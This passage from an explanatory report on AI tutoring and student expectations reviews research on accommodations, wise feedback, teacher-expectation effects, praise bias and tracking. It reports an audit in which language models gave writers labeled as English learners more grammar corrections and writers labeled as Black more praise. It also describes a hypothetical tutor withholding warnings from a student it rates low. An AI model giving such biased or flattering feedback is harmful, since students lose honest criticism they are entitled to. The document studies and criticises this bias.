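Special education has the clearest version of this distinction. An accommodation changes how a student accesses the work or shows what she knows, without changing the goal. Extra time and large print are common examples, and schools often have a legal duty to provide them. A modification changes the goal, for example by asking one student to add whole numbers while the rest of the class solves equations.

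The same help can be an accommodation or a modification, depending on what the lesson is for. Reading a passage aloud is an accommodation in history, but a modification in a test of whether a child can read. A calculator does no harm in a lesson on setting up equations, but in a lesson on long division it does the calculation the student is supposed to be learning. So a developer can't draw up one list of safe kinds of help, and the tutor needs the learning goal for each task.

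Good teaching in a second language follows the same rule. A teacher may give students a bilingual glossary or let them plan an essay in the language they know best, while holding their arguments to the same standard as everyone else's.

The founders of culturally responsive teaching expected a lot of students, though the approach is sometimes taken for a softer one. In the 1990s, Gloria Ladson-Billings, an education researcher who studied successful teachers of Black children, made academic success a requirement of what she called culturally relevant pedagogy. One teacher she described used rap lyrics the students knew to teach rhyme scheme, alliteration and figurative language, so they still had to learn how poetry works. Geneva Gay, who developed the related idea of culturally responsive teaching, wants teachers to build on the knowledge and experience students bring from home. The Hechinger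 Report notes that many educators argue this makes students more engaged, but an engaged student may still be doing work that is too easy.

### One weak paragraph, three replies

Suppose the student from Brazil has to write a paragraph that makes a claim and supports it with evidence. She writes:

> Schools should not ban phones at lunch. Phones are very importante for the students. Many students feel bad whithout phone. So the ban is bad idea.

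One possible reply corrects only the spelling of "important" and "without". If she does everything the tutor asks, she will hand in four correctly spelled sentences with no evidence in them. This reply holds her to a standard for spelling instead of the standard for argument, even though it looks strict.

Another reply praises her clear opinion and strong voice but asks for no revisions, so the tutor has accepted a paragraph that doesn't meet the assignment.

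In a better reply, the tutor asks how she knows that students feel bad without their phones, and tells her to add a fact or an example and explain how it supports her claim. The tutor also gives her a short glossary that explains "claim" and "evidence" in Portuguese, and invites her to draft the new sentence in Portuguese first. Of the three replies, only this one keeps the standard, because a classmate who grew up speaking English would have to add the same thing. The tutor can leave her spelling until the next draft, but has to address it eventually if it expects correct spelling from her classmates.

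The two poor replies are realistic. In an audit described by The Hechinger Report, language models gave more grammar corrections to writers labeled as English learners and more praise to writers labeled as Black.

### Wise feedback

Even accurate criticism can fail, because a student may wonder about the teacher's motives. A Black student with a white teacher may not know whether harsh comments reflect the quality of the essay or a prejudice about Black students' ability. The teacher has to criticise the work without discouraging the student, a problem psychologists call the mentor's dilemma.

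Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999), in *The Mentor's Dilemma*, tested an answer in two experiments with Black and white American undergraduates. Glessmer (2023), in *Currently reading Cohen, Steele & Ross (1999)*, describes the procedure. Each student wrote an essay by hand, and the researchers stapled the student's photograph to it so the student knew the reviewer would see their race. A week later, the student got handwritten criticism from a reviewer whose name suggested he or she was white.

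Some students received only the criticism, some also received general praise, and others received the criticism with a statement that the reviewer had high standards and believed, from the draft, that the student could meet them. This last approach, known as wise feedback, made Black students much less likely to suspect bias and more motivated to revise, while white students responded about the same in every condition. Adding praise did no better than criticism alone. In the second experiment, mentioning high standards without the assurance was not enough to restore Black students' motivation.

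Those experiments measured students' self-reported motivation, while *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) looked at what students did. In the first study, 44 seventh-graders, half of them Black and half white, wrote essays about a personal hero. Their teachers, all white, commented as usual. The researchers then attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting, and the teachers didn't know which students got which note. The wise note gave the reason for the comments as "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them." The control note said the comments were there to give the student feedback.

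Students could choose whether to revise. Among Black students, 64% of those with the wise note did so (7 of 11), against 27% of those with the control note (3 of 11). Among white students, the figures were 82% and 64%. With groups this small, a gap as large as the one among Black students would occur by chance, in one direction or the other, about one time in five even if the note had no effect. After adjusting for gender, teacher and first-draft score, Yeager and colleagues estimated the rates for Black students at 71% and 17%, a difference that just reached statistical significance.

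The second study repeated the experiment a year later with 44 new students and made revision compulsory, although only 35 handed in a revised essay. On a 15-point scale, Black students averaged 11.9 with the wise note and 9.5 with the control note, again after adjustment. White students averaged 12.2 and 11.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markers who didn't know the students' race or which note they had received also gave Black students higher scores after the wise note.

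In a third study, at a New York high school where most students came from low-income families, the researchers did not change the teachers' feedback. They gave 76 students a single online session of 15 to 20 minutes. Some read testimonials, presented as coming from older students, saying that teachers criticise work because they believe in the writer. By the end of the semester, Black students who had read these had grades 3.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than those in the control groups. They got a D or below in 23% of their core courses, compared with 43% for Black students in the control groups.

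A tutor could send the wise note to every student without knowing anyone's race. The data don't support identifying Black students and sending it only to them. The difference between the note's effects on Black and white students was not statistically significant for the main outcome in any of the three studies, and in the second study both groups made more of the corrections their teachers had marked. Trust predicted the benefit better than race did. Among Black students who had reported little trust in their school, the note raised the estimated score from 6.9 to 10.9, while among those with high trust it made no difference.

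### How well the results have held up

The first attempt to repeat the 2014 result in a new setting came a decade later. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) randomly assigned 94 undergraduates to a wise message or a control message and did not reproduce the earlier findings. Trust was high in both groups from the start, so there may have been little mistrust for the message to reduce. That explanation fits Yeager and colleagues' theory, but only a large trial among students who distrust their schools could confirm it.

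According to the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts, a follow-up published in 2017 linked wise feedback to fewer discipline incidents the next year and higher college enrolment more than five years later. That is a lot to expect from a note on an essay, and similar brief interventions have done badly in large trials. Alam, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2026) tested messages about belonging and the possibility of improving one's ability on nearly 12,000 students at two Canadian universities, and found no effect on grades. Those messages didn't accompany criticism of a student's own work, so the result lowers confidence in wise feedback without refuting it.

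Supporters are now training teachers to give this kind of feedback. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier field experiments as small-scale and reports a pilot that began with 36 teachers. Of the 27 who finished its hour-long online lesson, 55% then wrote a note that clearly met the definition. The pilot did not measure whether students learned more.

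Amplify (2024), an American education company, has proposed wise feedback in a white paper for an AI equity project, though it describes the research as limited. Software would include the right sentence every time, but a sentence that appears on every piece of work may soon mean nothing. Glessmer warns against adding a generic paragraph to all feedback because the assurance needs some evidence behind it. Yeager and colleagues gave their notes only to students with B and C averages because they thought a failing student would find the message insincere. The critic in all these experiments was also a person. A student may not care what a program expects of her, or may never have suspected it of prejudice.

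The case for holding the standard does not depend on the wise note having an effect. In the phone-ban example, the student needs to hear that her paragraph lacks evidence, whatever sentence comes before the criticism.

### Asking instead of guessing

A tutor can ask students what support they want. At the start it could offer everyone the same options: definitions in another language, text read aloud, shorter sentences, more time. The student from Brazil could choose Portuguese definitions without saying where she comes from, and a boy with dyslexia could turn on the audio without mentioning a diagnosis. Both could change their minds later, and any student could refuse the support. Someone who moved to the country last year may want every problem in English because she is trying to learn it.

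This is more precise than guessing from background. Under the third position, the tutor would give the girl and the boy who dropped the minus sign the same next equation, the same warning about signs, and the same choices of help.

Students don't always know what would help them, though, and some are too embarrassed to ask. The tutor can use their work to decide what help to offer. If a student solves 3*x* + 5 = 20 but misses a word problem that leads to the same equation, the tutor can offer to explain the words. The second and third positions are nearly the same here, since the offer depends on the student's answers. They still differ on the first day, when a tutor that took her first language into account could offer help in Portuguese before she got anything wrong.

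If a student discloses that she prefers Portuguese and the prompt records it, a language model may also expect less of her writing. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model judge her paragraph without seeing the preference, then using a separate step to put the criticism into words she can read.

### When support lowers the standard

Help can lower a standard without anyone deciding to lower it. In the phone-ban example, suppose the tutor adds a sample sentence to the glossary: "For example, students may need to call their parents." The student copies it into her paragraph, so the support for her claim comes from the tutor.

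Knowledge tracing can show how large the effect might be. In the earlier example, a student with an estimated 0.5 probability of knowing the skill passed after two right answers, on the assumption that someone without the skill would answer correctly 20% of the time. If hints raise that rate to 60% but the tutor still assumes 20%, it will pass her after the same two answers, even though the correct estimate is only about 0.75. About a quarter of the students it passes this way won't have learned the skill. If teachers give more hints to students from one background, more of those students will move on unprepared, although everyone who passes will be recorded as meeting the same threshold.

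The remedy is to withdraw help with the skill itself before deciding that a student has learned it. An algebra tutor can keep providing a Portuguese glossary indefinitely, but must withdraw hints about which step comes next. Success with help may not predict success without it, even when the help is well chosen. In a 1978 experiment, young children learned a construction task best from an adult who gave more help after a failure and less after a success. The experiment included only 32 children, eight for each teaching method, as Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*. *What it takes to tutor* repeated it with 285 three-year-olds. The adults followed the method about as accurately as in the original, but the children they taught did no better than the other children when working alone.

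Kindness can also lower expectations. Bonilla (2025), in *Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck*, asked 54 Stanford undergraduates to imagine scoring 65% on a calculus test. In one version, the professor comforted them, said that not everyone is a "math person" and promised easier tasks. In another, the professor suggested a tutor and promised harder tasks. In a third, the professor only expressed care. On a seven-point scale, motivation averaged 3.0 after the comforting version, 5.5 after the demanding one and 5.3 after the plain expression of care. The original 2012 study also found that comfort was demotivating. Nobody in the replication took a real test, and the comforting version combined easier tasks with a remark about lacking talent, so we can't tell which of the two lowered motivation. Teachers do use comforting language, and Tes, a British education magazine, reports a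 survey in which it was most common towards pupils with special educational needs and disabilities.

Cultural examples can be condescending in a similar way. A tutor that has only a student's nationality, Brazilian, might give her problems about football and carnival when she would rather have problems about chess. The teacher Ladson-Billings described knew which songs her students liked. A nationality in a profile field provides much less information, but the tutor can ask the student what interests her.

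### Goals that should change

Some students do need a different goal. A thirteen-year-old with a severe intellectual disability may gain nothing from studying linear equations this year but a good deal from learning to compare prices. Giving her hints until she gets the equations right would waste her time, and holding everyone to one standard would be unkind.

In the United States, a team that includes her parents and teachers sets such goals in a written plan and reviews it at least once a year. Her parents can see what the school has changed and challenge it. If a tutor began to accept less from her on its own, they would have no written change to challenge. The tutor should take the new goal from the people who know her, and then expect her to reach it.

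## Whether low expectations hold students back

A tutor's low estimate of a student can come true if it limits what she learns. Researchers have looked for this effect in human teachers since the 1960s.

### The Pygmalion experiment

In 1965, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, told teachers at an American elementary school that a new Harvard test could identify children who were about to spurt ahead. The test was an ordinary IQ test, and the researchers had picked the "spurters", about a fifth of the pupils, at random. The children took the test again eight months later. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported the results in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968).

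The named children gained 12.2 IQ points on average, compared with 8.4 for the others. Chance alone would produce an advantage that large about 2 times in 100. But almost all of the advantage came from 19 children in the two youngest grades.

| Grade | Children named as spurters | Their average gain | Other children's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
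| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 |

Rosenthal repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two middle-class schools in the Midwest and found no advantage in total IQ for the children named as spurters. On reasoning, one of the test's two parts, the results for boys and girls reversed. In the first school, the named girls had gained far more than other girls, while the named boys had gained slightly less than other boys. In the Midwest, the named boys gained over 16 points, compared with less than 9 for other boys, and the named girls gained about 5, compared with 15 for other girls. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported the reversal in a footnote and had no explanation for it.

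The psychologist Robert Thorndike argued that the test was too poor to support any conclusion. In one ordinary class, the average reasoning score before the experiment was so low that it implied most of the children had an intellectual disability. Young children's scores on a written test also depend heavily on whether they try the questions. Rosenthal replied that a faulty first score didn't invalidate a gain on the same test. Since he had chosen the spurters at random, bad scores should have affected both groups about equally. That defence works well for large groups, but first grade had only seven spurters. One false gain of 100 points would raise the average of seven children by 14 points, nearly the whole first-grade advantage.

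*Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) lists five spurters with implausible scores, including one whose score rose from 17 to 110 and another whose score rose from 113 to 211. Without those five, the difference between the groups disappeared.

Thorndike also suspected that teachers, who gave the second test themselves, had coached the children they expected to do well. A school administrator who didn't know which children were on the list retested three classes and got similar results, so coaching is unlikely to explain everything. The scores are still too unreliable to show how large the effect was, if there was one.

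The Pygmalion experiment also tested only high expectations. The researchers never told a teacher that a child would do badly, which would have been hard to justify. Evidence that low expectations hold children back therefore has to come from other research, though people often cite Pygmalion as proof.

### How well teachers already knew their pupils

By the early 1980s, other researchers had run similar experiments, with conflicting results. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combined the results of 18 experiments, including the original. On average, raising teachers' expectations raised pupils' IQ by 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two points on the usual scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points.

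Raudenbush suspected that many of the experiments had failed to change the teachers' expectations. In one, the researchers gave the false information to teachers who had known their pupils for months, and 61% of the teachers later said it had not led them to expect any improvement. He therefore sorted the experiments by how long the teachers had known their pupils.

| Weeks teachers had known the pupils | Number of experiments | Average effect, in standard deviations | In IQ points |
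|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −0.6 |

Prior contact accounted for more than half of the variation between the experiments. Some of that may be because researchers who reached teachers early also tended to make the false information more convincing. One of them falsified past grades as well as IQ scores.

Prior contact may also help explain the age pattern. In the experiments where teachers had had little contact with their pupils beforehand, the effect was 0.31 in the first two grades, almost nothing in grades 3 to 6, and 0.25 in grade 7. Young children being easier to influence would not explain why the effect returned in grade 7. Raudenbush suggests that teachers of the middle grades had already heard about their pupils from colleagues. Seventh-graders had often just arrived at a new school where nobody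 knew them.

His analysis also weakens the coaching objection but doesn't remove it. In the experiments with little prior contact, the effect was still 0.21 when the testers didn't know which children the researchers had named. However, in one of these experiments, which compared the two kinds of tester directly, the effect was 0.85 with testers who knew and 0.19 with testers who didn't.

The bottom row of the table gives some support for using background as a first estimate. Teachers who knew their pupils ignored false information about them, as a tutor should once a student has answered enough questions. The top row is more worrying, because false information changed results most when teachers did not yet know their pupils, and a tutor would use background at the same stage, when it has little other information about the student.

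### Accurate expectations and self-fulfilling ones

Teachers usually base their expectations on past work, not on information a researcher has invented, so a student they expect to do well may do well because they were right. Jussim therefore separates three things. An expectation can be accurate. It can bias the teacher's judgement, so that the same essay gets a better mark from a teacher who thinks highly of the writer. Or it can be self-fulfilling, meaning that it was wrong at first and the student's achievement changed to match it.

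To distinguish accurate expectations from self-fulfilling ones outside experiments, researchers measure teachers' expectations early in the year and students' test results at the end, then adjust for earlier achievement, family background and often motivation. Jussim estimates that accuracy explains two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and later achievement, and self-fulfilment explains the rest. If expectations correlated 0.6 with later results, for example, self-fulfilment would account for 0.15 to 0.2 of that. Jussim and Harber (2005) likewise concluded in their review, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, that self-fulfilling effects are typically small.

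The true average may be smaller still. In a later book chapter, also called *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim (2019) collected every such study he knew of that reported numbers. The simple average effect was 0.17, meaning that when a teacher's expectation was one standard deviation higher, the student ended up 0.17 standard deviations higher. Weighting the studies by size reduced this to 0.07. Effects were much larger in small studies than in big ones, probably because journals rarely publish small studies that find no effect.

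An average can hide large effects on some students. Jussim reports that some of the largest effects on record were among African-American students, students from poorer families and students with a history of low achievement. A tutor using background would most often start with a low estimate for these students. But Jussim says his conclusion about these groups is tentative because far fewer studies have examined it. Studies of subgroups also tend to be small, and small studies tend to produce exaggerated estimates. In the original Pygmalion data, Mexican-American children benefited somewhat more than others from high expectations, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

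It is also unclear whether low expectations harm students more than high expectations help them. In 2007, Jussim thought the best evidence suggested that high expectations had the larger effect. In a later chapter, he called the question unresolved because his own research had found large helpful effects while several other studies had found more harm.

Jussim says that diagnoses such as a learning disability shape teachers' expectations more than social stereotypes do, presumably because the diagnoses sound scientific. Schools often apply these labels wrongly. An AI tutor that reads "learning disability" in a student's profile has the same information as a teacher and may have no more reason to trust it.

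### Two teachers judging one student

Adjusting for past achievement can't fully settle whether a teacher was biased, because the teacher may have noticed something that isn't in the records. Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge (2016), in *Who believes in me?*, addressed this problem with a national survey of American tenth-graders, in which each student's mathematics and reading teachers reported how far they expected the student to go in education.

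Teachers expected 58% of white students and 37% of Black students to complete a four-year degree. Much of that difference could reflect unequal schooling and family income. Among students with similar family circumstances, grades and test scores, teachers were more likely to expect a degree from Black students than from white ones.

The researchers then compared the two forecasts for the same student. Write *E* for a teacher's forecast, and let *O* be 1 if the teacher is of a different race from the student and 0 otherwise. Leaving out differences such as the teachers' experience, subtracting one forecast from the other gives

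$$E_{\text{maths}} - E_{\text{reading}} = a + \delta\,(O_{\text{maths}} - O_{\text{reading}}) + \text{noise}$$

where *a* is any general difference between the two subjects. Whatever is true of the student in both classrooms, including ability and family income, cancels out. What remains is δ, the effect of having a teacher of a different race.

A non-Black teacher was 12 percentage points more likely than a Black teacher to expect the same Black student to go no further than high school. For white students, the teacher's race made no difference. The estimate for Black students is imprecise because only 720 of the 16,810 forecasts came from Black teachers, and a gap of anywhere from about 4 to 20 points would fit the data. The method also can't determine whether Black teachers were too optimistic, the others too pessimistic, or both.

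Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2020), in *Teacher Expectations Matter*, used the same survey to test whether the forecasts affected students' outcomes. They treated the two forecasts as imperfect measurements of the same prospects, so disagreements between teachers could help separate a teacher's influence from her accuracy. They found that raising a teacher's expectation by 10% raised the chance of completing college by about 1.2%. A student with a 50% chance would then have a 50.6% chance, which is a small gain for one student from one teacher.

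They also found that teachers were too optimistic about students of every race, but more so about white students. Their forecasts for Black students were therefore more accurate. If optimism helps students, Black students got less of that benefit because their teachers were more accurate about them. A tutor that used correct group averages could cause the same kind of harm, although making a forecast about college is very different from choosing the next equation.

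Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, measured how teachers' expectations affected test scores in North Carolina, where teachers rated each student's mastery on a four-level scale before seeing the state test results. Some teachers regularly rate students higher than their results justify. Hill and Jones measured each teacher's optimism using students from other years, then followed children as they moved between more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised scores by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The tests were multiple choice, so generous marking can't explain the gain.

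As a check, Hill and Jones tested whether the expectations of next year's teacher predicted this year's scores. They didn't, which is what one would expect if the current teacher's expectations were causing the gain. Optimistic teachers may still differ in other ways that help students. The gains didn't last into later years, but students who kept the same teacher for a second year gained even more from her optimism.

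Teachers' expectations have some effect, so researchers have tried to raise them. In a New Zealand trial, the education researcher Christine Rubie-Davies and her colleagues randomly assigned 84 teachers to a comparison group or to training in the methods of teachers who expect a lot of everyone. Pupils of the trained teachers made faster progress in mathematics. The training also changed how teachers grouped pupils and set goals, so the trial can't isolate the effect of changing teachers' beliefs. Jussim doubts that changing beliefs alone would do much. He calls the advice to simply expect a lot of every student "oversimplified, unworkable, and probably dysfunctional", because high expectations help only when students also get the means to meet them.

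### How an expectation reaches a student

A belief in a teacher's head can't affect a child unless it changes something the teacher does. Hill and Jones summarise four channels that Rosenthal proposed in 1973:

- Climate: teachers are warmer and more supportive towards students they expect to do well.
- Input: they teach those students more material, and harder material.
- Output: they give them more chances to answer, for example by waiting longer before moving on to someone else.
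- Feedback: they comment on those students' work, where other students may hear more about their behaviour.

A 1985 review by Harris and Rosenthal linked all four channels to both expectations and achievement, and found the strongest links for climate and input. Input is the easiest to understand, since even motivated students will fail questions on material nobody taught them.

The evidence on feedback is weaker. Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, studied 1,026 German first-graders and found that children tended to end the year with higher achievement if their teachers had expected too much of them, and lower achievement if their teachers had expected too little. In 19 classrooms, the researchers also recorded feedback. Teachers commented more on the performance of children they expected to do well, but this explained little of the difference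 in achievement. The children were six-year-olds learning to read and count, so the result may not apply to teenagers who depend on comments to revise an essay.

### Praise for weak work

A teacher who expects less of a student can sound kinder as a result. Positive feedback bias means praising some groups more than others for the same work. It often occurs with feedback withholding, which means leaving out substantive criticism that other students would receive.

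The American psychologist Kent Harber has studied this since the 1990s. Rutgers University's *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* lists his experiments with college students in 1998 and 2004 and with trainee teachers in 2010. In the 1998 experiments, white students commenting on poor essays went easier on the ideas and arguments, but not on mechanics such as grammar, when they thought the writer was Black. The writer would therefore have heard less about weaknesses in the argument.

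Harber, Gorman and colleagues repeated the test with working teachers in *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias* (2012). According to Live Science's *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students*, they gave the same deliberately bad essay to 113 white teachers in two school districts, one middle-class and mostly white, the other working-class and racially mixed. Teachers praised the essay more and criticised it less when they believed a Black or Latino student had written it. Washington Monthly's *The Soft Bigotry of Low Expectations Quantified* (2012) adds that teachers showed the bias toward supposedly Black writers only if they lacked support from colleagues and administrators, but showed it toward supposedly Latino writers regardless of support.

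The role of support suggests that some teachers soften their comments to protect themselves. Nishen and Kessels (2022) note that American teachers worry about being or appearing prejudiced, which may explain why they are more lenient. A teacher with that worry could be lenient with a student without thinking her less able.

Quinn (2022) seems to contradict Harber's research. Teachers who graded identical pieces of second-grade writing gave better marks when they thought the child was white, but the difference disappeared when they used a rubric with specific criteria. The two sets of findings probably differ because marks and comments serve different purposes. Nishen and Kessels distinguish a teacher's private judgement from the feedback the student sees, which the teacher may inflate. The same teacher could therefore give a Black student a lower mark and a kinder comment. Someone checking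 a tutor for bias would have to look at both marks and comments, since either could be fair while the other was not.

Harber's experiments measured the comments teachers wrote, not whether students learned from them. Withheld criticism very probably slows learning, because a student can't fix a problem she doesn't know about, but these experiments don't show by how much.

Kindness can also suggest to students that they have low ability. In the 1980s, the psychologist Sandra Graham gave children a task they would fail. An adult then responded with sympathy, anger or neither. Children shown sympathy were more likely to blame low ability, while those shown anger were more likely to blame a lack of effort. People tend to feel sympathy when someone couldn't have prevented a failure and anger when they could have, and children seem to infer the cause from the emotion.

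*It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math* (Rattan, Good and Dweck, 2012) found that instructors who thought mathematical ability was fixed were quicker to conclude from a single poor result that a student lacked it. They were also more likely to console the student and suggest easier work. The researchers, quoted in *The Psychologist*, warned about comfort "oriented toward helping them to accept their presumed lack of ability". They did not object to comfort that helps a student improve.

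Teachers seem to use such language most with students who already do badly. In the survey reported by Tes, "It's OK as long as you did your best" was more common with pupils with low earlier attainment. The evidence that this language demotivates students comes mostly from studies of imagined failures, such as the replication described earlier. Bonilla notes that experiments isolating the effects of different kinds of feedback are rare.

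### What carries over to a tutor

All of this evidence comes from human teachers, so we can only infer how it applies to software. Some of the climate and output channels should be weaker with an adaptive tutor, because it has no facial expressions and doesn't get impatient while a student thinks. But the input channel, which is the material a student is taught, is the tutor's main job. A tutor can give one student a different course from her classmates, whereas a teacher who expects little of her still teaches her the same lesson as the rest of the class.

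Teachers revised false beliefs once they knew their pupils, and Jussim reports that expectations were most self-fulfilling among rigid teachers, who don't revise theirs. A tutor that updates its estimate after every answer should be less rigid than a teacher. But if it starts every session from the same profile and keeps no record of what the student has done since, any mistake in the profile returns each time.

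The finding that gains from high expectations fade may also be less reassuring for software. Children usually change teachers every year, so a pessimistic teacher may follow an optimistic one, but a student could use the same AI tutor from age eleven to sixteen. In North Carolina, a second year with the same teacher strengthened the effect of her expectations, and nobody has measured the effect of five years.

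A school's teachers differ, so some of their errors cancel out, but a single AI model applies the same tendency to everyone who uses it. England's planned tutors could reach 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. Suppose a tutor rated them all one level too low on North Carolina's scale, and this had the same effect as a teacher's low rating, a loss of 0.07 standard deviations. If half the pupils would otherwise have reached a given mark, nearly 3 in every 100 pupils, or about 12,500, would now fall below it, although hardly any of them would notice a difference.

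An AI tutor is unlikely to detect on its own that its feedback is too lenient. Suppose it warns a boy about dropping a minus sign but doesn't warn a girl who makes the same mistake, because it has a low estimate of her ability. If she drops a minus sign again the next week, the tutor may treat the mistake as confirmation of that estimate, even though it never warned her. A teacher who is too lenient may hear about it from a parent or the student's next teacher, but a tutor would need someone to compare its comments on the two students' work.

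It is less clear whether students would read an AI tutor's sympathy as pity. The children in Graham's study were responding to an adult who had watched them fail. A student may assume that software consoles everybody, in which case the message would reveal little about the tutor's estimate of her ability. But if she gets an easier problem straight after the message, she can infer that the estimate is low.

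## Whether easier work helps the students who are given it

Easier work is sometimes appropriate. A student who can't yet subtract a negative number will learn little from an equation that requires it, and a good teacher would go back a step. Most research on when easier work helps comes from schools and colleges that practise tracking, placing students in separate classes, groups or courses by measured or presumed ability.

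Arguments about tracking often mix two claims. The first is that students learn more from work that fits what they have shown they can do. The second is that a school can tell in advance who needs easier work, and should put those students in a lower class for a term or a year. An adaptive tutor can act on either claim. It acts on the first if it goes back to negative numbers because a student has missed three questions on them, and on the second if it goes back because her family has a low income.

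### Fitting lessons to pupils in Kenya and India

The best-known experiment in favour of tracking took place in 121 Kenyan primary schools. In *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2010) wanted to separate two opposing effects of tracking on weaker pupils. Losing strong classmates should hurt them, but having a teacher who can pitch lessons at their level should help.

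Duflo and colleagues assigned first-graders to classes at random in 61 of the schools. In the other 60, they split pupils by initial achievement, with the stronger half in one class and the weaker half in another. After 18 months, pupils in these tracking schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Both the weaker and the stronger half gained.

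In the untracked schools, pupils who were placed by chance with stronger classmates scored higher. Duflo and colleagues therefore concluded that the weaker pupils gained from tracking because teachers could teach to their level, and that this benefit outweighed the loss of strong classmates. Comparing pupils on either side of the cut-off provides a check on this conclusion. Those just below it, who were the best in a weak class, did about as well as those just above it, who were the worst in a strong class.

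The result depends on the teaching that weaker pupils would otherwise have had. In the researchers' model, weaker pupils gain most from tracking when teachers have reasons to teach to the top of the class. Teaching to the top is much less of a problem with a tutor that already chooses each student's next question.

In India, the charity Pratham developed a method called Teaching at the Right Level. Teachers or volunteers give each child a short test and group children by what they can do, whatever their age or grade. A ten-year-old who can read words but not sentences practises sentences. *Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016) reported randomized trials of ways to expand the method. In Haryana, where government teachers used it during the school day, it raised language scores by 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's volunteers ran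 40 days of intensive camps in schools, plus 10 days in summer, and scores rose by 0.70 standard deviations. That would take a child from the 50th percentile to about the 76th, a very large gain for an education programme.

Other versions did little or nothing, including some that trained teachers but then gave them no further support. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies*, a later paper by the same team, describes both the designs that failed and those that worked. Angrist and Meager found in *Implementation Matters* that the reported effects of this kind of teaching vary by an order of magnitude. Most of the variation came from how fully people carried out the programme and whether teachers or volunteers delivered it.

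These trials are strong evidence for fitting work to what children can do, but they don't support using background, because the groups came from the children's own test results. The alternative in the schools in these trials was what Banerjee and colleagues call an "over-ambitious uniform curriculum", and many children were years behind it. Their position was very different from that of a thirteen-year-old who dropped one minus sign.

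### What lower tracks teach

The education researcher Jeannie Oakes has been the main critic of tracking in the United States. Her 1985 book *Keeping Track* drew on observations of about 300 classes in 25 secondary schools. Students in high-track English classes read literature and wrote essays, while those in low-track classes spent more of their time on worksheets and basic skills. Low-track students who did well on the worksheets still hadn't practised writing essays, so they had little chance of moving to a higher track.

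*The Student Grouping Study* (Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reviews more recent research in England and reports the same problem, that lower groups tend to get less qualified teachers, lower expectations and a narrower curriculum. Some schools try to compensate, for instance by making the lower classes smaller.

All this could make lower tracks harmful even if every student were in the right one, but the overall effect on test scores seems to be small. A 2016 summary of earlier meta-analyses, by Saiying Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations for separate classes. It found larger gains from grouping within a class (0.19 to 0.30) and from teaching children from different grades together by level in one subject (0.26), which is close to what Pratham does. Hodgen and colleagues point out that none of the meta-analyses it summarised is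 of high quality, and that much of the research is American and over 25 years old. The advantage of grouping within a class may not be reliable either. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Within class grouping in maths*, a correlational study, found no association between such grouping and the mathematics scores of English six- and seven-year-olds.

To provide better evidence, Hodgen and colleagues compared 28 English secondary schools that taught mathematics in mixed classes with 69 similar schools that used sets, the English term for classes grouped by attainment in one subject. The study covered ages 11 to 13 and ran from 2022 to 2024. The table shows how students in the mixed classes did compared with those in sets.

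| Students | Difference, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.03 |
| Low earlier attainment | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Eligible for free school meals | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |
| High earlier attainment | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |

Teaching students in sets did no detectable harm to poorer students or to those who started behind, and any harm was probably no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. High attainers appeared to do worse in mixed classes, and lesson observations suggest why. Mixed lessons moved at a pace closer to that of bottom sets than top sets, and the extra tasks for strong students often had little to do with the lesson. The clearest loss in the study was therefore among students whose work was probably too easy.

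Low attainers in mixed classes were also less confident in mathematics than those in sets, which contradicts some earlier research. Students may feel better doing easier work alongside others doing the same than struggling next to the strongest students in the class. A student working alone with a tutor might feel neither effect.

The schools in this study had chosen their own way of grouping, so they may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. About 29% of students also dropped out of the final analysis. *Does the Student Grouping Study really support a call to back setting?* argues that hospitals would not switch treatments because of a headline result like −0.05 with an interval that includes zero. Hodgen himself told Tes, in *Why mixed-ability teaching is down, but not out*, that he hoped schools would not change overnight. A randomized comparison would be better, but NFER's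 *Best Practice in Setting* reports that schools were largely reluctant to take part in an earlier attempt at a trial of mixed classes.

### Putting weaker students into algebra

A Californian school district tested harder work for weaker students more directly, in a random-assignment study that Thomas Dee and Elizabeth Huffaker reported in 2024. The district normally sent ninth-graders with low scores to a remedial pre-algebra class, but it placed some straight into ordinary algebra, with teachers who had received extra training. Two years later, these students scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar students who had taken the remedial class, and their stronger classmates did no worse.

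Harder courses don't always help. In the early 2000s, the Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district in North Carolina moved many more students into algebra a year early. Charles Clotfelter, Helen Ladd and Jacob Vigdor found that these students got lower algebra scores and were no more likely, and in some cases less likely, to pass the later courses on time.

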